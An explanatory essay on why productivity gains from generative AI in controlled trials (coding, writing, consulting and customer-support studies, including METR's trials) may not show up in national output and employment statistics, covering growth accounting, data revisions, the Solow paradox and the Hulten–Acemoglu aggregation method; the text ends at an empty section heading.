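# Why productivity gains from generative AI in controlled studies may not show up in national output and employment statistics

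## What an experiment measures and what national statistics measure

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in answer to a request. It became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists soon began to test how it affects people's work. Most of their controlled studies found that workers with an AI tool did particular tasks faster or better than workers without one. National figures for output, productivity and employment are much harder to interpret. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, the National Academies (2025) concluded that AI had substantially raised productivity on certain tasks but had so far had minimal effect on aggregate productivity. US productivity growth has picked up since 2023, but economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI.

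Experiments and national statistics measure different things, which is part of the reason gains in one may not appear in the other. A researcher might find that a translator with an AI tool finishes a page in 18 minutes instead of 30. The official productivity figure is the inflation-adjusted value of nearly everything American businesses produce, divided by all the hours worked to produce it. Many things can affect whether the 12 minutes saved on a page show up in that figure.

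### The experiment

Researchers usually study a single task within a job, such as drafting a letter or answering a customer's question. In a randomised trial, they decide by chance who gets the AI tool, so the two groups differ only in access to it and any sizeable difference in results is probably due to the tool. Some studies use the second-best method, a staggered rollout, in which a company gives the tool to some staff earlier than others for its own reasons.

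Experiments report their results as changes in time, quantity or quality. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, collects examples of each. Software developers with a coding assistant finished a set programming exercise 55.8% faster. Customer-support agents resolved 14–15% more issues per hour. Graders who did not know which professionals had used ChatGPT rated those professionals' writing 0.4 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread.) The percentages for time and quantity are not interchangeable, because a translator who goes from 30 minutes a page to 18 cuts the time by 40% but raises pages per hour by 67%.

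None of these units is money. A few researchers do measure revenue or profit, and their results can differ. Imas cites a five-month experiment in which some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs got an AI business adviser and the rest did not, with no significant average effect on either measure. Study conditions also tend to be favourable, since participants often have instructions to use the tool and some training, which, as Imas points out, many workers elsewhere lack.

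### The national figure

Government statisticians start from value added, which is the value of what a firm produces minus what it buys from other businesses. Suppose a translation agency bills its clients $1,000,000 in a year and pays $300,000 to other businesses for software, electricity and freelance editing. Its value added is $700,000. Subtracting the $300,000 prevents double counting, because that amount already appears in the suppliers' sales. The sum of value added across the whole economy is gross domestic product (GDP).

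To compare output across years, statisticians remove the effect of price changes from spending with a price index called a deflator. If AI lowers the price of a translated page from $40 to $30 and clients order a third more pages, the translation agency's revenue stays the same. The increase in output appears in the statistics only if the deflator reflects the lower price.

Labour productivity is output, adjusted for price changes in this way, per hour worked. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, part of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, defines those hours broadly, including coffee breaks and time spent waiting for a broken machine to be fixed, but excluding paid holidays. So if the translator spends her 12 minutes on a longer coffee break, output and hours stay the same, and so does labour productivity. It rises only if someone produces more with the time or if her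 agency pays for fewer hours.

Employment is counted separately and is only a rough measure of AI's effect on work. For its productivity statistics, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs rather than people, so a person with two jobs is counted twice. A job also counts as one whether AI does none of its tasks or half of them.

The headline productivity series covers only the business sector, which made up about 77% of GDP in 2025. It excludes government, households and non-profit institutions. Statisticians estimate output in those sectors mainly from workers' earnings, a method that implies roughly zero productivity growth. If a civil servant uses an AI tool to handle twice as many applications, this does not directly raise the headline figure, even if applicants benefit.

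### Splitting productivity growth into its sources

Output per hour can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with better technology. Workers may have more equipment, or the workforce may have become more experienced. Economists separate these sources with growth accounting, a method that the American economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957:

> growth in output per hour = contribution of capital deepening + contribution of worker skills + TFP growth

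Capital deepening is an increase in the equipment, software and buildings available per hour worked. Its contribution is the growth in capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of costs. The contribution of worker skills is the growth of a "labour composition" index multiplied by labour's share of costs. The index groups workers by characteristics such as age and education, and gives more weight to the hours of groups that earn more. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. Statisticians calculate it by subtraction because they cannot observe it directly.

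In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 3% in a year and hours worked by 1%, so output per hour grows by about 2%. Capital grows by 4%, so capital per hour worked grows by about 3%. Capital accounts for a third of costs and labour for two thirds.

| Source | Growth | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital per hour | 3.0% | 1/3 | 1.0 |
| Worker skills | 0.3% | 2/3 | 0.2 |
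| TFP | the remainder | – | 0.8 |
| Output per hour | 2.0% | – | 2.0 |

If growth in output per hour rises from 2% one year to 2.5% the next, an AI tool may have made every firm a little more efficient, raising growth in total factor productivity (TFP) from 0.8% to 1.3%. But growth would also reach 2.5% if firms had spent heavily on data centres, capital per hour had grown by 4.5%, and nobody's work had become any more efficient. The same could happen if customers returned after a slow year and kept half-idle staff busy again. Economists call this a change in utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use the workers and equipment they already have. Unless statisticians adjust for it, it is counted as TFP growth and looks like an improvement in technology.

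The data-centre case is awkward because it involves AI, but not in the way the experiments tested. Building capacity to run AI models raises capital per hour worked whether or not the models save the translator any time. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster compared labour productivity with a TFP series adjusted for utilisation, and found that labour productivity had grown faster since 2022. They read this as a sign that workers have more and better tools, without the broader gains in efficiency that TFP should capture.

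The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits the 2.2% growth of private nonfarm labour productivity in 2025 into 0.9 points from capital, 0.4 from labour composition and 0.8 from TFP. (The parts do not quite add up because of rounding.) The average skill measured by labour composition can rise even when no worker learns anything. Labour composition grew by 2.8% in 2020, when businesses laid off younger and less-educated workers in the pandemic, and fell by 0.8% the year after.

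The method also assumes that firms pay workers and owners of capital what they contribute to production, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. If either assumption is false, the error is counted in TFP, along with the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of business from less productive firms to more productive ones. TFP growth is therefore a poor measure of technical progress, and an even poorer measure of the effect of AI.

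### Who compiles the US figures, and how far they move

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the productivity figures. It takes output from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA)'s GDP estimates. For hours, it relies mainly on a monthly survey of employers, from which it removes paid leave, and it uses a household survey to add off-the-clock work and the hours of the self-employed. BLS publishes labour productivity quarterly, with a preliminary figure about five weeks after the quarter ends and a revised one about a month later. It publishes TFP annually.

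Quarterly growth rates are annualised to show what a year's growth would be if the quarter's pace continued, which makes small changes look large. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of nonfarm business productivity growth in the third quarter from 3.6% to 4.9% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Output per hour actually rose about 1.2% during those three months, and the revision raised its estimated level by about 0.3%. Growth over the full year was 2.4%.

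Nearly all of that revision came from output. Mutikani (2026) reported in the Reuters article *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the BEA had raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. Earlier in the year, in its August release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had raised first-quarter growth from 0.3% to 0.8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) also revised private business TFP growth for 2024 from 1.3% to 1.5%. Its first TFP estimate for any year uses six broad types of capital, while later estimates use ninety. An AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point a year would be valuable if it lasted, but it is about the size of an ordinary revision.

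### Solow's remark

A similar gap between a visible technology and its measured results appeared with computers in the 1980s. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) reviewed Stephen Cohen and John Zysman's book on American manufacturing for the New York Times Book Review. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing, but said they had no need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan, and added: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

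Economists came to call this the Solow paradox, and by the end of the 1990s they had many explanations for it. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews some of them, including the argument that computers were not everywhere in an economic sense, because they made up only a small share of GDP and of the capital stock.

US productivity growth accelerated in the mid-1990s, and from 1996 to 2004 output per hour in the business sector grew by 3.3% a year. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026) recounts that the figures arriving in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, and that only later revisions put its start before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because they conflicted with the boom in computer investment and with what executives were telling him. According to the St. Louis Fed, national accountants began to count software spending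 as investment in 1999, which together with other changes raised the estimates of productivity growth for the decade. Solow changed his mind too. *Solow's computer age quote* (Yoram) traces his 1987 sentence to its source, and a reader added a quotation from a later interview in which Solow said, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics."

The precedent shows that a missing effect can be delayed, or present but unmeasured, but not that every promising technology leads to a boom. Daly notes that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices also helped the economy of the 1990s. Writing about AI before ChatGPT, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described a "redux" of Solow's paradox and argued that optimism about a technology is compatible with disappointing past statistics. A technology that requires businesses to reorganise, as electricity did, should produce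 both optimism and disappointing statistics for a while.

### The puzzle as it now stands

Solow's version no longer quite fits the United States, because measured productivity growth has risen. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, against 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. Economists cannot easily say how much of the increase is due to AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think it mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far. Imas held a similar view until March 2026, when upward revisions to the data persuaded him that AI's gains were starting to show.

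The US national accounts contain no line item for AI's economic impact (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*), so researchers have to estimate it indirectly. They also have no control group. The researcher studying translators can compare those who used the tool with those who worked without it, but nobody can observe how the US economy would have performed over the same years without AI.

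The other approach is to begin with the task and work upwards. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, warned that gains on tasks do not automatically become measurable productivity. They can shrink on the way, or arrive years later. (Some gains also never pass through a task study at all. In a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs that Imas summarises, firms' productivity gains came more from new products and better reach to customers than from cutting costs.) For the translator's 12 minutes to reach the national figure, the following has to happen:

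1. The gain holds up in ordinary work, on the texts that translators actually get and without a researcher's instructions.
2. The task fills enough of the nation's working hours to matter. A 40% cut in the time for something that takes up 2% of the week frees 0.8% of the week.
3. People who do the task use AI for it, and do so regularly.
4. Translators or their employers turn the freed time into more output or fewer paid hours.
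5. The rest of the process keeps up. A page that is ready by noon reaches the client no sooner if the editor can only look at it on Thursday.
6. The gain outgrows the cost of training staff, checking the AI's work and reorganising the business, much of which comes first.
7. Statisticians capture the extra output, with a deflator that reflects changes in price and quality.
8. Economists manage to tell the result apart from ordinary investment, busier workers, a changing workforce and the next revision.

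## How large the gains are in controlled studies

In most controlled studies, people with an AI tool worked faster or produced better work than people without one. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence up to September 2025 and put the productivity gain at roughly 20–60% where researchers set the task and 15–30% in experiments at real workplaces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the same ranges. Results from individual studies vary much more. Programmers with AI finished in less than half the time in one trial but took 19% longer in another.

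### Tasks set by researchers

The best-known figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server, a program that reads a request for a file and returns the right response. They randomly chose which programmers could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types and that then ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model. The task was complete when the program passed twelve automatic tests, which the programmers could see from the start. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

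That number is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 21% to 89%. The averages include only the 35 people in each group who finished. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, and the tests were the only check on the quality of the code. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot. Even so, *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, found that this was the most often repeated productivity number in the literature it covered.

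*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with Google engineers, using a task closer to their usual work. The researchers trained all the participants on Google's AI coding features, then told half of them to switch the features off. Those who kept them on were about 21% faster.

The standard reference on writing tasks is an experiment that Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran in early 2023 with the first public version of ChatGPT. They gave 453 university-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, short assignments from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email to colleagues. The half with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time than the rest, and graders from the same occupations scored their texts higher.

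Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One set of 18 tasks followed the development of a new product, from brainstorming ideas to writing the marketing copy. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster and received much higher marks for quality. The researchers also designed a task that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. The consultants had to advise a company on its brands using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the spreadsheet was misleading to anyone who did not read the notes carefully. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Many of them accepted GPT-4's answer, which was wrong but well written.

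The brand task shows that a gain on one task is weak evidence of a gain on another, even for the same people using the same tool. It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks the tool will help with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the term "jagged frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does not. Newer models would probably manage the brand task, but they still fail at others.

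### Trials in real workplaces

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents doing their normal work while their company gradually gave them an assistant based on an early GPT model. The assistant suggested replies as agents chatted with customers about technical problems. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

The Chinese online retailer Alibaba tried something similar, with a much smaller effect. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a four-week randomised trial in early 2024 with 5,940 agents who handled returns, refunds and late deliveries. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents with access to it identified the problem 7.9% sooner, but the whole chat became only 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Identifying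 the problem takes just over half a minute on average. Much of the remaining time can go on contacting the seller or waiting for a back-office system to approve the refund, which the assistant did not speed up.

The average was also small because agents often ignored the suggestions. On a typical day they used one in fewer than three out of ten chats, and 18% of the agents never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of using the suggestions, rather than just having access to them, and put it at 4.1% of chat time. That estimate is more useful to a manager deciding whether to recommend the tool to an agent, but the 1.1% is a better guide to the effect on a company's output, and eventually on a country's, because it includes people who had the tool and didn't use it.

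In the largest workplace trial in programming, Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a third large firm they did not name. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more work, measured mainly by the number of pull requests, and the gain was concentrated among junior staff, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the product. The results from the individual firms were noisy, so the pooled 26% has a wide margin of error. In its summary of the literature, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that other field experiments with programmers found no significant change in merged pull requests.

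### Experienced programmers who were slower

In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial meant to resemble ordinary programming more closely than a set exercise does and to measure productivity more strictly than a count of pull requests does. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

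The programmers listed 246 bugs and new features that they wanted to work on anyway, each taking about two hours. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each item, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because they wrote the list before the coin flip, their work could be measured by whether each item was finished rather than by lines of code or pull requests, which someone with an AI tool can easily increase by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

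Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. The share of time with no visible activity also rose somewhat. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the programmers' deep familiarity with them, and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge shared by everyone on the project. They thought AI could well have produced a large gain on a small new project or on code the programmer had never seen.

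The programmers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, an error of about 39 percentage points. Academic economists and machine-learning experts who saw a description of the study were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

People sometimes underestimate the gain, so one can't simply mark down every survey. Peng's freelancers, for example, guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, which was too low. Self-reports also depend on what people are asked. In early 2026 METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending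 on the wording of the question. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for extra tasks that it does quickly and that they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project didn't need one. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

### Why METR could not repeat its trial

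METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, AI systems that can carry out a whole programming task largely on their own. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considered the data unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger.

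The main reason was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks, chosen by coin flip, without it. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding anything that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so leaving them out makes the average gain look smaller. METR had also lowered pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off people who would have accepted the inconvenience for more money.

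Timing tasks had also become harder. Programmers would start an agent on one task and work on something else until the agent finished, so they did not know how many minutes to record for each. They never completed some of the tasks randomly assigned to manual work, and one participant completed none of them.

The 2025 trial probably had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe neatly. The participant found it plausible that AI had slowed the work down at the start of the study, but much less plausible with the models released towards its end.

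Some of these trials measure time and others output, so the table converts all the results into output per hour.

| Study | AI tool | Participants | Reported effect | As output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelance programmers | 55.8% less time | +126% |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT, 2023 | 453 professionals | 40% less time | +67% |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, product tasks | GPT-4, 2023 | 758 consultants | 25% less time | +33% |
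| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own tools, 2024 | Google engineers | 21% less time | +27% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers | 26% more pull requests | +26%, if hours stayed the same |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-based assistant, 2020–21 | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues per hour | +15% |
| Ni and colleagues | Alibaba's assistant, 2024 | 5,940 support agents | 1.1% shorter chats | about +1% |
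| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 16 open-source programmers | 19% more time | −16% |
| METR, returning programmers | Agents and other tools, late 2025 | 10 open-source programmers | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, new programmers | Agents and other tools, late 2025 | 47 open-source programmers | 4% less time | +4% |

The difference between set tasks and ordinary work is even larger in output per hour than in the ranges usually quoted. The large gains on set tasks are mostly reported as cuts in time, while the workplace gains are mostly reported as increases in output, and a percentage cut in time equals a larger percentage increase in output per hour.

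### Why the gain may be smaller in ordinary work

Researchers tend to choose tasks that suit AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classified tasks by how much knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks and how much context a person needs. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. A toy web server, for example, is unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the code the model was trained on, as Becker and colleagues point out.

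Participants also receive clear instructions. Peng's freelancers got a written specification and twelve tests they could use to check whether they were done. An employee updating a ten-year-old billing system may spend the morning finding out what the finance department wants, and an assistant that writes code quickly helps little with that.

Graders also have to judge the quality of the work, and they can assess only the work itself, not what happens when it is used. They can mark a press release for style and clarity, but not for whether any newspaper prints it. Different measures of quality can also give different results. In the Alibaba trial, customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents with AI, but were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The researchers would have reported better service if they had looked only at ratings, but no improvement in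 quality if they had looked only at repeat contacts.

An experiment that stops after one task with AI can miss what happens when people later work without it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they answered far fewer questions about their own program correctly. When everyone then had to extend their program without the agent, the students who had used it lost most of their advantage.

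Gains can fade over longer periods too. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that produced more after adopting Cursor, but whose extra output had vanished by the third month. Their own data from Microsoft show no clear decline over nearly four months, so fading is not inevitable. However, very few studies have followed the same workers for a year or more.

Finally, people who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually keen on it, and paid participants have good reason to use a tool they have just been shown. At Alibaba, where agents could choose whether to use the AI tool, they handled most chats without it. Outside experiments, use varies even more between occupations.

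### Why trials may understate today's gain

Most of the figures above describe tools that few people would choose now. In 2022, Copilot completed lines of code. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A randomised trial takes months to run and often years to publish, so its results describe an earlier generation of AI. For example, the Alibaba experiment took place in January and February 2024, but the final version of the paper is dated November 2026.

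Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated how the gains differ between generations of AI coding tools. They used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person one year earlier. They counted commits, which are sets of code changes that a programmer saves together. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. The study was not randomised, so part of the increase may reflect people adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. However, they found that the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, and that adopting coding tools without AI did not produce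 the same pattern. Commits are also an early stage of the work, and finished releases rose much less.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers at Microsoft who got access to two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in January 2026. Over the next four months, early users merged 24% more pull requests than a statistical model predicted from the output of colleagues who never used the agents. The engineers already had older versions of Copilot, so the 24% is the agents' additional effect, and the gain over working without any AI is presumably larger. The researchers acknowledge that the users chose themselves, that a pull request is not a measure of value, and that Microsoft sells one of the two products. As a check, they applied the same method as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and, as expected, found no effect.

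Trials also tend to use people who are new to the tool. Peng's participants watched a one-minute video about Copilot before they started. In METR's first trial, only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. At Alibaba, use of the assistant rose steadily over the four weeks, which suggests that agents were still getting used to it. It is less clear how much practice would help. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed experienced Cursor users about as much as the others, and that programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

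Studies that assign one task at a time also miss the time a person can save by supervising several agents at once. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of its technical staff's work with Claude Code in January 2026 and used a language model to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. Estimated time savings for the seven people ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, with the highest for the person who ran the most agents in parallel. METR regards these numbers as a soft upper limit because people choose tasks that AI is good at, some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand, and the language model tended to estimate longer times than the staff did.

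The largest claims come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and it is a big assumption that quality has not fallen.

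A better model does not guarantee a bigger gain, though. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues this for coding, and notes that earlier field experiments could not have settled the question because they compared working with AI to working without it, never one model to another. Still, agents that can finish whole tasks probably help programmers more than the autocomplete of 2022 did, and the data from GitHub and Microsoft suggest the same. There is far less evidence on recent models for writing, consulting and customer support, and the older estimates could be too high or too low.

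### Who gains most

In many of the early studies, AI helped weaker and less experienced workers most. In an earlier version of the customer-support study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) reported a 34% gain for new and low-skilled agents and almost none for experienced ones. They found some evidence that the assistant's suggestions, learned from the best agents' chats, spread those agents' practices to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents gained little. In the consulting experiment, people who had scored below average before getting GPT-4 improved by 43%, and the rest by 17%. Noy and Zhang also found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. Peng and colleagues reported larger benefits for less experienced programmers, although in their small sample the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

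Part of this convergence may have little to do with skill. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that on simple tasks many participants paste the AI's answer unchanged. If the submissions are nearly identical, their scores move closer together, but the weaker writers have not become better at writing. In Balepur's study, students who knew little about web programming did as well on the first task with the agent as those who knew a lot, but they understood less of what they had handed in.

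The best workers can even do worse with AI. In the published version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small declines in quality among the most skilled agents. At Alibaba, agents whose customer ratings were in the top fifth before the trial received lower ratings once they had the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well. Agents there handle two or three chats at a time, and when the top performers used AI, they spent longer in their other chats before returning to a waiting customer. METR's first trial fits this pattern, since AI slowed the programmers most on the tasks they knew best.

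There are exceptions. At Microsoft, the gain from agents was larger for junior engineers and senior managers than for those in between. Among the Kenyan entrepreneurs whose experiment Imas describes, those whose businesses were already doing well benefited from the AI adviser, while the weaker ones lost money by following it. Choosing which advice to take requires judgement, which the adviser could not supply. For complex tasks in general, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether stronger or weaker workers gain more.

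These differences affect how well a study's average gain applies to other workforces. All 5,940 agents in the Alibaba trial had been in the job for less than a year, and most had started four or five months before. A company with mostly long-serving staff would probably gain less from the same tool, and if its best workers perform worse with it, the company might be better off giving it only to newcomers.

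## How a gain on one task adds up to a gain for the economy

A trial can show that an AI tool saves translators 40% of their time on a page, but not what share of the economy translation makes up. To estimate the effect on the whole economy from such results, most economists use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied it to AI, and several later estimates use the same method with different numbers. The results range from 0.07 to about 1.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Most of the disagreement is about how much work AI will affect, rather than how much it will help with that work.

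### Hulten's theorem

For AI, the theorem comes down to one multiplication:

> TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion a year and spends $10 billion of that on translation. If AI cuts the cost of translation by 20%, the same pages cost $8 billion, and workers and equipment worth $2 billion a year are free to make something else. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.2%, which is translation's 1% share of output times the 20% cost reduction. If prices reflect costs, what those workers and equipment produce next is also worth about $2 billion, so the calculation doesn't require knowing where they went or who bought the translations.

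The weight in this calculation is called a Domar weight. For an industry, it is total sales divided by GDP. For a task that people do, it is the task's share of all wages times labour's share of national income. If drafting letters accounts for 2% of all wages and labour receives 60% of national income, the weight is 1.2%.

The result is exact only for very small improvements, in an economy with competitive markets where doubling all inputs doubles output. Real improvements are larger, and the formula weights them by the task's share of spending before the improvement. If translation becomes 90% cheaper and clients order fewer than ten times as many pages, translation takes up a smaller share of their spending, and the next improvement frees fewer resources. The formula then overstates the gain, especially where tasks depend on each other and the slower ones hold up the rest.

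For moderate gains, the formula's error is small. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, compares the formula with the exact solution of a model in which tasks depend on each other. In the paper's middle scenario for 2030, the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the formula's inputs.

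Market power is harder to allow for. If a firm charges far more than its costs, its share of spending does not reliably show how much an extra hour of work there would produce. Moving workers into or out of such a firm also changes total output in ways the multiplication does not capture.

The formula also covers only existing tasks done more cheaply, so it leaves out new products and faster research. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, regard their estimate as a possible lower bound for that reason, although they add that weak competition among AI suppliers could reduce the gain. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that it adds little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because new ideas take decades to accumulate. They think the true effect is probably larger, because their model leaves out some ways research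 could speed up automation.

Finally, the formula gives the gain in TFP, but output per hour usually rises by more, because higher productivity makes it profitable for firms to buy more equipment. If capital grows as fast as output, the gain in output per hour is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.6% becomes a gain of 1% in output per hour. Automation can widen the difference, because machines that take over a task are themselves capital. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by about 3% by 2030 but GDP rises by 8.3%. Some published forecasts are for TFP and others are for labour productivity or GDP, and comparing them directly is a common mistake.

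### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu breaks each factor in the multiplication into two. The affected tasks' share of GDP is the share of tasks that AI could help with times the fraction of those where using it is profitable. The cost saving is the saving on labour times labour's share of the task's cost.

Twenty percent of tasks are exposed to AI, based on a study by Eloundou and colleagues that rated whether a language model could substantially reduce the time each task takes. A task counts as exposed even if no one uses AI for it.

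**Share profitable to automate: 23%.** Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the costs of the time, American firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do. Computer vision is software that interprets images, for example to check loaves in a bakery. Acemoglu applied the figure to AI in general. Together, the first two inputs mean that AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years.

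**Saving on labour: 27%.** Here the trials come in. Acemoglu averaged the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% from the customer-support study. He left out the 55.8% from the Copilot trial because its task was so narrowly defined. (The 14% is a rise in output per hour, but converting it into a cut in time would lower the average by only about one point.)

AI saves the translator's time but does not reduce her office rent. Because labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the task, a 27% saving on labour reduces the total cost by about 14%.

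Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier version of the paper put labour's share at 57%, which gives 0.7%. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the official figures.

The second input looks the weakest. A camera system for a bakery has to be built and trained for that bakery, whereas the same chatbot can draft a letter for a bakery or a law firm. Aghion and Bunel also point out that keeping the share at 23% for a decade means assuming that AI does not get cheaper.

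### The same formula with a result ten times larger

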